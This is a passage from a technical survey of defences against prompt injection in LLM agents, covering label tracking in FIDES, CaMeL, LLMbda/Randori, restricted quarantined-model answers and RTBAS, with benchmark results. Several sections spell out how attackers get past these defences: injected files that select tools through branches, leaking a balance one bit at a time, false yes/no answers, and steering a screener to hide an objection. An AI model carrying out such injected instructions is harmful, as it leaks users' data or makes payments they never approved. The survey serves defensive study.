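In practice, FIDES covers more implicit flows than it guarantees, especially for integrity. If the planner opens #approved, its context becomes untrusted and the trusted-action rule blocks the payment. Text that the model writes after reading a secret inherits the secret's label, so the permitted-flow rule stops many messages whose wording reveals nothing. However, a hidden variable keeps its own label. An agent could store a public web page in one, read the staffing plan, and then forward the page to Marco only if his name is on the list, because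 the page's label would still allow it to be sent.

Garby and colleagues object that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, as in programs that turn text into code. They add that a reviewer of a run cannot tell whether FIDES let a value through as an intended exception or missed a leak.

### Plans fixed in advance

When a CaMeL program branches on a hidden value, the interpreter's strict mode applies the condition's label to everything that depends on the condition. The interpreter can then block an email whose text is fixed but whose sending would reveal a secret. It still misses assignments in branches that the program skips.

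CaMeL completes tasks much less often with its policy checks on, but the available measurement covers all the checks together, not strict mode alone. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs with the checks off and 18 with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 34 with them off and 18 with them on. The 37.5% completion rate with checks on is the same as the rate Costa and colleagues' basic planner reached in banking with its own checks on.

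In *SPA*, flow checks lower the completion rate on AgentDojo by about 25 points when every task counts equally. Branches can account for at most 9 of those points, because a condition decides whether a later action happens in only 9 of the 97 tasks. Loops over untrusted lists may add to the loss, but *SPA* attributes most of it to untrusted arguments. The 9 tasks compare with 20 that Costa and colleagues classified as data-dependent, a category that includes requests to follow whatever a file says.

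AgentDojo therefore probably understates the drawbacks of tracking branches for agents that do more conditional work. For example, nearly everything an office assistant does when it handles requests as they arrive depends on who wrote and what they wanted.

f-secure, a design from *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024), sits between a complete plan and the ordinary loop. It adds steps to its plan one at a time but keeps untrusted results away from the planner. *SPA* criticises it for not checking the integrity of the arguments in every tool call, so a step that is already in the plan may still process an attacker's data. Planning one step at a time also gives implicit flows more opportunities. If a planner learns anything about a hidden result before it chooses the next step, even just that the last step failed, untrusted data can shape the rest of the plan.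 The FIDES planner that chose a Slack channel by the visible length of its message list was steered in this way.

### A proof of non-interference

Garby and colleagues show that an agent language can enforce the stronger property. The interpreter for their LLMbda calculus tracks a program-counter label as well as labels on values and conversations. Code inside a conditional runs under the label of the condition. Code that a model writes runs under the label of the conversation that produced it, so if the model has read a stranger's email in that conversation, any program it then writes is labeled untrusted.

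The interpreter also protects the conversation from implicit flows. In one example, a program sends a model a message that x is false. If a secret bit is true, the program then sends a second message to set x to true. Finally, it queries the model for x. The interpreter stops the program when it tries to send the second message. Raising the conversation's label inside the branch would not be enough, because the conversation would stay public whenever the bit was false.

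In the JavaScript study, Staicu and colleagues found that a monitor that follows this rule and stops at such writes raised 5.46 times as many alarms as one that waits until the program uses the changed value. In LLMbda, the rule applies only to conversations, because the language's variables never change.

Language models choose their replies at random, so the theorem compares probabilities. Take two starting points that differ only in data an observer may not see, and let μ and ν give the probability of each outcome the observer can see. Some probability may be missing from μ and ν, because a run can go on forever or stop at a policy violation. Exact non-interference would require μ = ν. The theorem proves a slightly weaker property, which is that some ω exists with

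μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every outcome q, and the sum of ω(q) ≤ 1

In other words, the observer could see a difference only because some runs never finish. This limits how much the two cases can differ:

½ · the sum of |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (s + t) / 2

where s and t are the probabilities that a run from each starting point does not finish. If every run finishes, both are zero and the observer learns nothing. If 10% of runs from one starting point and 30% from the other fail to finish, the difference is at most 0.2.

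The theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that models write during a run, and it assumes nothing about how a model replies. Garby and colleagues checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. The guarantee depends on people labelling the sources correctly and placing checks before consequential actions, and on all tools and data sources being part of the program. The experiments simulated the bank account and files inside the language.

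Endorsing untrusted data gives up the integrity guarantee for that data. But Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement cannot expose a secret, regardless of what is endorsed or which untrusted inputs an attacker chooses.

Their test agent, Randori, needs endorsements to be useful. It also needs a way to correct its programs without using real data, because an error message from a real run would taint the next attempt. Randori therefore tests and corrects its program on artificial data until it works, and only then runs it on the real account. The planner may include endorsements in the program, but it has to write them before any real data arrives.

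On the banking tasks, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2, 36 with Qwen3.7-plus and 31 with MiMo-v2.5. Without endorsements, it completed 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and 26 with MiMo-v2.5. These numbers are higher than CaMeL's 18 with its checks on, but Randori implements only a subset of CaMeL's policies, and with just 16 tasks the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more. The results still count against the claim that non-interference must make an agent useless, because Randori completed over half of its runs without endorsements while satisfying a stricter property than FIDES does.

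### What an attacker gains from one branch

If the planner writes the plan in advance, an attacker who controls a condition in it can only choose among actions already in the plan, and that choice is often of little use to the attacker. For example, if an agent creates a calendar event whenever an email requests a meeting, a stranger can add an event by sending a request, but that is roughly what the user asked for. Blocking the event would stop useful work while preventing very little harm.

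Alex's invoice is different because the condition is the safeguard. Even if the amount and account are right, the payment is wrong if Priya never approved it. The same goes for a request to change a password if a transaction looks suspicious, or to release a file once a colleague has agreed. In these cases, one false answer about the condition defeats the purpose of the request, and a policy that checks only arguments offers no protection against it. A sensible policy would require a trusted condition for payments but not for calendar entries. To enforce this, the program has to track the program-counter label separately from the argument labels.

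Many branches together can give an attacker full control. One banking task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on this task without policy checks, the planner sometimes wrote a loop that read instructions from the file and had a branch for each available tool. Anyone who could edit the file could then call any of those tools, even though the plan was written without access to the file and fixed before the first tool call. Two attacks succeeded this way. With the checks on, all the attacks in the completed runs failed. Fixing a plan in advance protects the user only as far as the plan limits which actions untrusted data can select through its conditions.

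Randori's two failures, out of 1,296 attacked runs, also involved instructions in a file. The user asked the agent to pay as the file directed, the attacker replaced the file's contents, and the planner had endorsed those contents. Without endorsement, the same attack failed, but so did the legitimate payment. Tracking branches more precisely would not help, because the user had let whoever writes the file decide the payment.

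A branch that depends on a secret reveals the answer to one yes-or-no question. That is enough to leak whether a merger will go ahead or whether Marco is on the list, but it reveals very little of a password or a long document unless the attacker can ask again. Asking again is easy if an injected instruction can write the branches. It can tell the agent to open one page if a balance is above 10,000 euros and another if not, then repeat this with narrower ranges. This is the strongest reason to want more than explicit secrecy in an agent whose planner reads untrusted text. It matters less when the plan is written in advance, because its few conditions come from the user's request.

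A system can check whether untrusted data influenced a choice instead of labelling everything the agent does after reading that data. *Ghost in the Agent*, for instance, has a language model judge whether the agent would still have made a tool call if neutral text had replaced the untrusted source. For Alex's invoice, the correct answer would be no, so even a more accurate check would keep the restrictive label and block the payment.

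Labels also cannot protect an action that an attacker wants to prevent. Suppose Alex asks an agent to freeze a bank card if an email from a shop reports an unknown purchase. A thief who can alter the email would remove the report, and the agent would do nothing. A strict program-counter label makes this worse. Freezing the card is a consequential action that depends on untrusted data, so the program would block the freeze even when the report is genuine.

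## Sub-queries to a quarantined model that may return only restricted answers

In a data-dependent task, the planner's next step depends on untrusted data, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A quarantined model can read the email and answer only yes or no, so the planner doesn't have to read it. The sender may be able to make the answer false, but can't use it to give the planner an instruction, such as to forward the mailbox. A policy can therefore let the planner keep more permissions after receiving the answer than after reading the email.

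### The Dual LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two language models and an ordinary program called the controller. The privileged model receives the user's requests and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools, because Willison assumes an attacker may take it over at any moment. The controller runs the tools, stores results under variable names and passes data between the models.

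For example, if a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the quarantined model writes the summary and the controller stores it as $VAR2. The privileged model replies with a sentence containing that variable name, and the controller replaces the name with the summary for the user.

Willison's main rule is that unfiltered text from the quarantined model must never reach the privileged one, since a malicious email can make a model repeat the injection in its output. He allows one exception, for when the quarantined model only sorts text into fixed categories, because the controller can check that the output is exactly one of them before passing it on. FIDES builds on this exception. Zhou and colleagues generalise the pattern differently, using sub-agents that keep their tools.

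Some systems called "dual-LLM" don't enforce any restriction on the quarantined model's answers. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of groups of agents, includes a "dual-LLM" defence in which the privileged model reads summaries written by the quarantined one. A prompt tells the quarantined model to leave out untrusted web addresses and anything that looks like an instruction, but nothing forces it to comply. Results for this defence are therefore weak evidence about restricted answers.

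Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. The user also still sees text from the quarantined model, so even if the privileged model never reads untrusted text, an attacker could have the quarantined model display encoded private data and ask the user to paste it into a website.

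### A query with an output schema

In FIDES, the planner can call a query tool with a question, one or more hidden variables, and an output schema that restricts the answer, for example to yes or no, or to one item from a list. The program gives the question and the variables' contents to a quarantined model and stores the answer in a new variable. The planner can pass that variable to another tool without reading it, or read it with the inspect tool.

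Constrained decoding enforces the schema. A language model normally assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes how, before each pick, a separate component checks which tokens could continue the output without breaking the constraints and sets the probability of all the others to zero. If the schema allows only "yes" and "no", the model can't produce anything else, even if an injection has taken full control of it.

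Asking for a format in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) reports that vendors' structured-output features vary in how strictly they enforce a schema. It also cites a test of six constrained-decoding frameworks on about ten thousand real schemas, in which support for schema features varied substantially. As Willison proposed, the program around the model should therefore check each answer before the planner can read it, which takes one line of code for a yes/no answer.

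The permitted answers also have to come from a trusted source. If a program builds the list from Slack channel names that strangers can choose, the planner will read a stranger's text whenever it reads an answer. The quarantined model can instead return a position in the list, which the program later replaces with the name.

### Labels that include a type

Costa and colleagues add the type of an answer to its label. They order types by how much information a value can carry:

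yes/no ⊑ fixed list ⊑ free text

A label is then a pair (ℓ, μ), where ℓ is the security label and μ is the type. The join is taken on each part separately, as in other product lattices.

A yes/no answer about a stranger's public post is labeled ((U, L), yes/no), while an unrestricted summary of it is labeled ((U, L), free text). A policy can allow a consequential action after the planner reads the answer but forbid it after the planner reads the summary. The policy can make a similar exception for yes/no answers about secrets.

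Costa and colleagues give the user's request the lowest label by default, so its type in the combined lattice is yes/no, although the request is free text. This makes sense if the type measures only how much information the planner could have received from restricted data. If the request had the type "free text", joining it with a stranger's yes/no answer would give ((U, L), free text), the same label as the stranger's whole post. Developers would also have to give the type yes/no to any other trusted text that the planner reads, or the exception would stop working.

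### A meeting request in five calls

In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to read the three latest emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES can do this in five calls. The table shows integrity and type but not confidentiality.

| Call | Result or action, with its label | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the emails | #emails: (U, free text), hidden | (T, yes/no) |
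| 2. Ask the quarantined model whether #emails contains a meeting request | #answer: (U, yes/no), hidden | (T, yes/no) |
| 3. Inspect #answer | the planner reads "yes" | (U, yes/no) |
| 4. Have the quarantined model extract the event's details | #details: (U, free text), hidden | (U, yes/no) |
| 5. Create the event from #details | tool choice: (U, yes/no); argument: (U, free text) | depends on the tool's result |

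The context becomes untrusted at call 3, so the ordinary trusted-action rule blocks call 5, just as it would if the planner had read the emails. The event goes through only if the policy accepts a choice of tool labelled (U, yes/no). Costa and colleagues consider such a policy reasonable because a yes/no value on its own is unlikely to lead to a prompt injection.

Including the type in the label also keeps later results hidden from the planner. With plain integrity labels, HIDE shows the planner every further untrusted result once the context is untrusted. If the context label is instead (U, yes/no), another email labeled (U, free text) is still more restrictive than the context, so HIDE keeps it in a variable.

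The exception covers only the decision to create an event. The date, time and participants still come from the email as free text, so the policy must also allow untrusted arguments. If it allows untrusted participants, the email's sender can choose who gets an invitation. A more careful policy would accept an untrusted title but require trusted participants.

The planner can also use one query to have the quarantined model choose among several actions. Costa and colleagues suggest options such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email. The planner inspects the choice and then makes the corresponding calls.

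### How much an answer can carry

An answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits of information. If the planner reads k answers with n₁, n₂, …, nₖ possible values, there are at most n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ combinations, so the maximum total is the sum of the maximums for each answer. For example, k yes/no answers have at most 2ᵏ combinations and carry at most k bits.

The same number limits how many plans the hidden data can lead to. If the planner's random choices and all its other inputs are fixed, its behaviour depends only on the answers. Each yes/no answer can at most double the number of possible plans, even if the planner chooses each question after seeing the previous answer.

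| Answers the planner reads | Different plans, at most | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no answer | 2 | 1 |
| One choice from three tasks | 3 | 1.6 |
| Five yes/no answers | 32 | 5 |
| Twenty yes/no answers | 1,048,576 | 20 |

An attacker who controls every answer can therefore only choose among the plans that the planner would make for some combination of permitted answers. This is a large improvement over an injection that lets the attacker ask for anything. It limits the number of possible plans, but not the damage that one of them might do. If the question is whether Priya approved Marco's invoice, a one-bit answer is enough to release the 400 euros. A thousand possible plans may do little harm if they differ only in the hour of a reminder.

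The bound protects short secrets badly. Fourteen yes/no answers are enough to identify a four-digit PIN, because 2¹⁴ is more than 10,000.

### Repeated questions

The type label doesn't record how many answers the planner has read. Joining yes/no with yes/no gives yes/no, so the context has the same type after fourteen answers about the PIN as after one. If the planner then writes the PIN into a message, a policy that releases yes/no answers about secrets will also release the message.

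A finer list of types would not solve this, because joining any label with itself leaves it unchanged. A label could instead be the set of answers that contributed, such as {answer 1, answer 2}. Joining two labels would take their union, and the program could add up the capacities of the answers in it. Or the program could keep a budget outside the labels and treat the context as free text once the planner has read, say, five bits. Costa and colleagues state their bound only for a single yes/no answer.

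A planner that reads only restricted answers has little reason to ask for a PIN digit by digit, so tasks that involve many decisions are a more realistic problem. If an agent chooses one of three actions for each email in an inbox, an attacker who sends ten emails gets to make ten of those choices. A budget would limit how many choices the attacker gets, but an agent that runs all day would eventually use up the budget, and label creep would return in a slower form.

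A single query can have the same problem. Costa and colleagues suggest batching several questions into one query to save time, but a record with ten yes/no fields can carry up to ten bits, and its type should reflect that. If the quarantined model can also choose the length of a list, there is no fixed limit on how much information the answer can carry.

### Wrong answers in the right form

A schema controls the form of an answer but not whether it is true. If the quarantined model is asked whether an email requests a meeting, an email that doesn't can tell the model to answer "yes", and the answer will pass every check. An attack may not need an instruction. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) considers models that judge whether a solution to a maths problem is correct and must reply with one of two verdicts. It cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues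 that a "solution" that is little more than a colon or the word "Solution" can get a passing verdict.

Extracted details are even easier to falsify. In an example from *SPA*, an invoice contains the attacker's account number, and any schema that accepts valid account numbers will accept it. As with Bob's address, the policy must require a trusted recipient to prevent the theft.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses such cases by comparing an agent with a reference version whose quarantined model answers honestly. Both run the same fixed plan, so they can differ only in the answers. Whether a false answer matters depends on what the plan does with it. If the plan branches on an answer, the answer influences what happens next through an implicit flow, which labels that follow only the data can miss.

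Failures also carry information. CaMeL's quarantined model, for instance, can reply that it doesn't have enough information. This gives a yes/no question three possible outcomes, which raises the limit from 1 bit to about 1.6, and an attacker may be able to trigger the third outcome at will. If the planner asks again, each attempt gives the attacker another choice. The failure reply also has to be a fixed signal, because a written explanation of what is missing would be free text, as would an error message that quotes a malformed answer.

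Such signals add up over repeated attempts, as in the CaMeL retry loop that *The LLMbda Calculus* criticises. *SPA* prevents this by ending the request when any stage fails, without reporting the failure to the planner. However, harmless failures also end the task.

Accepting a restricted answer in a consequential action is therefore a form of endorsement. Whoever writes the policy lets an untrusted party decide a particular question, and the schema limits which answers that party can choose.

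### Tests of restricted answers

The AgentDojo results for FIDES don't show how well restricted answers work. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the version they tested because they found it unnecessary for most of the tasks. As Garby and colleagues point out, the evaluation also never used the exception for small values, so opening a yes/no answer made the context as untrusted as reading an email. The absence of successful attacks is therefore no evidence about the security of policies that accept such answers, and the completion rates don't include the tasks that the exception might recover.

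Those could be at most the 20 data-dependent tasks out of 97. The travel task of booking a hotel if its rating is above 4 suits a restricted answer. In a published run, FIDES queried the quarantined model, opened a one-word answer, "true", and made the reservation. With policy checks on, the reservation would have needed the exception. But many of the 20 tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which a yes/no answer can't replace. Results for CaMeL and *SPA* don't provide the missing evidence either, because their planners never see the answers.

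Jacob and colleagues (2025) tested restricted answers directly in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. A quarantined agent converts untrusted data into a "handoff" that follows a fixed schema and consists of values such as numbers, choices from lists, and arrays of these. A privileged agent reads the handoff and acts on it. The system has no labels, but in label terms its designers endorse every handoff in advance.

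They built three such agents:

- A shopping agent gets a relevance score and a support score for each product review. It sees the median of each score and the number of reviews, but none of the text.
- A calendar agent arranges a meeting by email. The quarantined agent turns the other person's emails into a list of time slots and keeps the meeting's description in a hidden variable.
- A bug-fixing agent gets a description of the bug as a category, an expected scope and a list of places in the code.

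| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended → defended (%) | Attacks succeeding, undefended → defended (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8 → 22.4 | 31.7 → 0 |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0 → 91.0 | 63.0 → 0 |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3 → 45.0 | 98.9 → 0 |

The zeros follow from the design, because the attacks were written instructions and the privileged agents never saw the attacker's text. The instructions told the shopping agent to leave the product's page, the calendar agent to send the user's calendar data, and the bug-fixing agent to create an unrelated file. Jacob and colleagues say their method does not prevent misleading handoffs, and the tests don't measure how often an attacker could use one to change a decision.

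The harm a misleading answer can do depends on how the agent uses it. The shopping agent takes the median of five scores, so one false score can move the result only to a neighbouring score, but an attacker who writes most of the reviews can still control the median. The calendar test counted an attack as successful only if a marker from the user's private event descriptions appeared in an outgoing email. Someone who keeps rejecting the proposed times could learn when the user is free without triggering this check, although arranging any meeting by email reveals some of this information.

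The handoffs also carry far more than a few bits. The calendar agent's list covers about 60 one-hour slots in a week, so even if each slot can appear only once and in a fixed order, a single email can convey around 60 bits. The protection here comes mainly from the fact that a list of times doesn't read as an instruction. That is a plausible reason for a model not to obey it, but it is not a guarantee like the one that comes from counting the possible plans.

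The restriction did not measurably reduce performance on the two simpler tasks. But the shopping agent completed few tasks even without the defence, and the calendar test had only 100 pairs of simulated people, so a small reduction could have gone unnoticed.

### Tasks that need the text

Details matter in bug fixing. Jacob and colleagues tested the bug-fixing agent on 180 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. The quarantined agent reads the report and investigates the code. It then hands off one of 52 bug categories, one of three scopes and any number of code regions. Each region has a file number, one of eight roles, and first and last line numbers.

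Next, a planning model with a clean copy of the code reads the handoff and writes three repair plans in ordinary language. It never sees the report, so it can't copy an injection from the report into the plans. A quarantined judge, which can read the report, compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one. The final agent receives the handoff and the chosen plan and repairs another clean copy. The final agent can therefore use free text that a trusted model wrote, while the untrusted report influences only which text it gets.

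Even so, the agent fixed 81 of the 180 bugs instead of 123. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to the written context in real issues, which is important for finding the right repair. A category and some line numbers can be enough to locate a faulty function, but not to show that it should return an empty list instead of raising an error. Designing the schema also took considerable trial and error on a separate set of issues. Jacob and colleagues expect stronger models to help.

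The restricted design completed 45% of the tasks without asking for approval, about a third fewer than an unprotected agent. A labelled agent that read the whole report would need approval to edit the code under any policy that requires a trusted context for edits. Jacob and colleagues report no agent that worked without any information from the report, so it is unknown how many of the completed tasks the restricted design could have done from the code alone.

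Restricted answers don't help when the user wants the agent to follow someone else's instructions, such as the to-do list in an email or the payment directions in a file. A planner could have the quarantined model match each instruction to an item on a list of all the planner's tools and extract the arguments into hidden variables. Every answer would fit its schema, but anyone who could edit the file could then choose any tool, as happened with the loop that CaMeL's planner wrote for the banking task. Tasks that need free text only in their output, such as forwarding a summary, don't benefit either, because hidden variables already handle them.

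## Generating the answer again from fewer inputs

Restricted answers don't help a planner that has to read full text, but the planner may not need everything it has read. If an agent answers a question from ten documents and the nine trusted ones would have been enough, the program can hide the tenth and run the model again. The new answer's label is the join of nine labels instead of ten.

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues developed this method for models that answer from retrieved documents. Their paper, *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, first appeared in 2024 and was published in a journal in 2025. Zhong and colleagues built a related system, RTBAS, for agents that call tools.

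### When fewer documents are enough

The method of Siddiqui and colleagues first lets the model answer from its full context C. Call this answer y. For any label L′, let C|L′ be the documents in C with labels at or below L′. The program then scores y twice, once with all of C in view and once with only C|L′. It accepts L′ if

U(C) − U(C|L′) ≤ λ

U(S) = −(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the i-th token of y when it sees the prompt, the documents S and the earlier tokens. Without the minus sign, U is the perplexity, a standard measure of how surprising a model finds a text. If every token has a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1/0.8 = 1.25. The developer chooses λ, the rise in perplexity that still counts as "about as good".

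Suppose Alex's agent has four documents about a business trip. The calendar, the company's travel rules and an internal hotel list are trusted, but the fourth, a stranger's web page, is untrusted. The only lower label to try is T, which keeps only the first three documents. The perplexities below are invented, and λ is 0.2.

| Alex's question | Where the answer is | Perplexity with all four | Perplexity without the web page | Label of the final answer |
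|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the price limit for hotels? | travel rules | 1.1 | 1.1 | T |
| What does Hotel Nord cost? | hotel list and web page (both 140 euros) | 1.1 | 1.2 | T |
| What do guests think of its breakfast? | web page | 1.2 | 7.5 | U |
| What does Hotel Nord cost, if the web page now gives 170 euros? | the two sources disagree, and the model first answered 170 | 1.3 | 9.0 | U |

The second row shows how generating the answer again differs from tracking influence. The web page may well have influenced the first answer, so that answer's label was correct. The new answer can still have a less restrictive label because the hotel list supports the same answer and the model writes it without the web page. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that a trusted source can endorse an untrusted claim by repeating it.

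In the fourth row, the web page's owner keeps the label high by contradicting a trusted document. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can make the system less useful by adding distracting documents. If Alex needs a trusted answer anyway, the program can skip the comparison and retrieve only trusted documents, which gives 140 euros with the label T.

### Searching for the lowest label

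With more labels, the program has to search. Testing every subset of n documents would mean 2ⁿ tests, but removing a document is pointless unless it lowers the label. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore search the labels:

1. Start with the label of the full context.
2. Try each label directly below it that some combination of the documents would have.
3. If the first answer still scores within λ, continue downwards from that label. Otherwise, abandon it and everything below it.
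4. Return every accepted label that has no accepted label beneath it.

In an example from the paper's test data, each of four documents has its own label. Document A gives one person's social security number and date of birth. B gives a second person's number, C gives the second person's date of birth, and D gives both. For a question about all four facts, the search accepts ABC, ABD and ACD but rejects BCD, which lacks the first person's details. It ends with two labels, ABC and AD. Neither is below the other, so the application must choose one.

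The search finds every lowest label only if extra documents never make the answer less likely. Irrelevant documents can distract a model, so the search may miss some. If each document has its own label, the number of model calls can grow exponentially with the number of documents. Zhong and colleagues estimate 16 to 64 extra calls for a typical lattice with four to six levels, but this seems too high for levels that form a single chain, where the search stops at the first failure.

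After choosing a label L′, the program runs the model on C|L′ and returns only the new answer, labelled L′. As in the labelled loop, the answer carries the labels of everything the model read to produce it, but the model read less in this run.

Siddiqui and colleagues also tried a kNN language model, which mixes two predictions for each token:

p(y | x, C) = γ · p_kNN(y | x, C) + (1 − γ) · p_LM(y | x)

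The first term comes from looking up similar passages in the documents, and γ sets its weight. The second comes from an ordinary model that is given the prompt x but none of the documents. Hiding a document changes only the lookup, so the program needs just one extra model call no matter how many labels it tries.

### Results for retrieved documents

The tests used two sizes of Llama 2, a model family from 2023. The baseline, introspection, simply asks the model which documents mattered.

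| Test | Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal records: all lowest labels found exactly | search with documents in the prompt | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| | search with kNN model | 53.1% | 57.8% |
| | introspection | 1.6% | 12.7% |
| News: label lowered where possible | search with documents in the prompt | 56.7% | 39.3% |
| Agent conversations: label lowered where possible | search with documents in the prompt | 85% | 95% |
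| | introspection | 45% | 80% |

The personal records are the hardest case for the search, with 14 documents and 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible labels for each question. The news test has pairs of trusted and untrusted articles, and a lower label was possible for 647 of its 3,465 questions. The agent test has only 40 short conversations, and a lower label was possible in half of them.

The first two tests probably overstate how well the method works, because the program scored the correct answer from the dataset instead of the model's own. In the agent test, the program made no errors when it scored the dataset's answers, but the 85% and 95% figures are for answers that the model wrote. According to the paper's summary, the method also brought an improvement in at least half of the possible cases on every dataset, but the larger model fell short of that on the news articles.

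In the news test, 23% of the labels lowered with the smaller model, and 19% with the larger one, were lowered too far and left out a label that the correct answer required. The new answer is then worse, but it still contains nothing from the hidden article. In the agent test, Siddiqui and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 1 by the words they shared, in the same order, with a reference text. Regeneration barely changed the score when a lower label was justified, but lowered it by more than 0.3 when the answer needed the untrusted document that had been removed.

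The best λ also varies with the kind of data, and was higher for news than for personal records. Values far from the best one sharply reduced accuracy, so a developer has to tune λ on data that resembles the agent's real work.

### RTBAS: masking before each tool call

RTBAS applies the idea throughout an agent's run. It divides the history into regions, such as a whole message or one field of a tool result, and gives each region a label. Before each message from the model, it does the following:

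1. A screener marks the regions that are relevant to the next message.
2. The program joins the labels of the marked regions. Call the result ℓ.
3. It masks every region with a label that is not at or below ℓ. Unmarked regions at or below ℓ stay visible.
4. The model writes its next tool call from the masked history, and the call gets the label ℓ.
5. If the policy forbids a call with that label, the program asks the user.
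6. The tool's result gets the join of its own label and ℓ.

The program keeps the full history and masks it again for each call, so the label can become less restrictive between calls. In Alex's six-step task, the invitation for a date that Alex chose could lose its untrusted label, because the agent doesn't need the emails or the web page to write it. But the agent does need Nadia's address from the private address book, so Alex is still the only permitted reader and the program still has to ask.

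Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. The first uses a second language model as a judge, which reads the history, with numbered markers around each region, and lists the regions that the next step needs. The second uses attention. The agent's model writes a draft from the full history, then a small open model processes the history and the draft. For each region, the screener summarises how strongly the draft depends on it, using the attention weights and the effect of changing them on the draft's probability. A small neural network turns these summaries into a yes or no for each region. Zhong and colleagues trained the network on 40 AgentDojo cases, and it was right 81% of the time on test data.

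An injection that takes over the draft is likely to make its own region look relevant. In one of Zhong and colleagues' measurements, attention shifted strongly to the tool result when a model followed an injected instruction. Because the region looks relevant, it stays visible, the label stays untrusted and the policy blocks the call. This stops the attack but can also keep the agent from finishing the user's task.

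### What RTBAS recovered

Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The program skipped any call that broke the policy, without asking anyone, so the scores measure unattended work. With no attacker present, utility was 10% lower with the judge and 7.4% lower with the attention screener than for an unprotected agent. In travel and workspace, RTBAS scored about 5% higher on average than the unprotected agent. Results were much worse in Slack, where the agent completed 33% of tasks with the attention screener and 22% with the judge, because many Slack tasks ask the agent to read an untrusted page and act on it. Both methods still did better there than labelling with the whole history or hiding everything untrusted.

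Under attack, the loss was below 1% with the judge and 3% with the attention screener. RTBAS stopped every attack that broke the policy, but in one workspace case the injection was in text labelled as the user's own, so the program did not track it.

The losses are much smaller than in Costa and colleagues' tests of the basic labelled planner, where policy checks halved GPT-4o's completion rate. But the two groups chose their labels and policies separately, so masking may account for only part of the difference. The attention screener may also have had an advantage because its training data came from the same benchmark.

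A second test covered privacy, with 37 tasks in payments, flight booking and shopping. Zhong and colleagues decided by hand which calls should need the user's confirmation because they use private data. The table converts their rates to numbers of tasks. (The paper's definitions of its two error rates seem to be swapped, so the table follows its discussion of the results.)

| Method | Tasks with needless requests | Tasks with missing requests | Tasks completed if the user refuses every request |
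|---|---|---|---|
| Hide all private data and never ask | 0 | 19 | 35% |
| Ask before every call | 11 | 0 | 0% |
| RTBAS with judge | 3 | 4 | 40% |
| RTBAS with attention | 6 | 4 | 43% |

When a request is missing here, the agent has usually carried on without data it needed, such as a card number for booking a flight. This lowers utility but does not reveal the data.

About 70% of the time, the judge identified exactly which kinds of private data a call used. The attention screener did so 57.3% of the time, hardly better than the 56.7% from assuming that every call uses all the private data. A user who wants to share a card number but not a passport number would therefore gain little from the screener's labels.

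Both screeners roughly doubled the cost of an average banking task, from 1.5 US cents to 2.8 with attention and 3.2 with the judge. The time rose from 4.4 seconds to 8.7 and 9.7 respectively.

### What a screening mistake costs

If a screener marks too much, the label stays high and the user gets needless requests. If it marks too little, the program may hide something the model needs. Zhong and colleagues write that neither mistake can compromise security, because the model never sees data more restricted than the label of its output.

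Later tests suggest that the second mistake is common with the attention screener. Xu and colleagues retrained it on their own data and tested it on single model calls whose output repeated a planted name, number or web address word for word. It detected 42–77% of these flows, depending on the model, while their own method detected all of them. Štorek and colleagues, who used RTBAS as their attention baseline on three agent benchmarks, also report that their method consistently did better. Both groups were promoting competing methods, but missing a word-for-word copy is clearly an error.

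Regeneration's main advantage over attribution that only relabels the original output is that each such error makes the answer less useful instead of letting restricted data through with too low a label. This is because the second run cannot copy a value that the program has hidden.

Regeneration also works when content is repeated, whereas methods that judge influence by removing one passage at a time can give wrong results. Xu and colleagues found that such a test did little better than chance on some models when the prompt held two more copies of the passage. The search by Siddiqui and colleagues hides all documents above the chosen label at once. This removes every untrusted copy, and any copy that remains is a trusted source for the new answer.

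But an agent can also do harm because an input is missing. Suppose Alex asks an agent to pay Marco's invoice for 400 euros unless Priya has objected. Priya has objected, in a trusted note that only she and Alex may read. If the screener marks only Alex's request, ℓ is (T, everyone) and the program masks the note. The model may then make the payment even though Priya objected. The policy allows the payment because its label is trusted, and that label is correct for everything the model read.

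### A leak through the choice of subset

An attacker might cause that mistake on purpose. Suppose the history also holds an email in which Marco says that Priya's notes have nothing to do with invoices. The judge reads the whole history, so the email may lead it to leave the note unmarked. The program then masks both the email and the note. Marco's text never reaches the model that makes the payment, but it has kept Priya's note from reaching that model.

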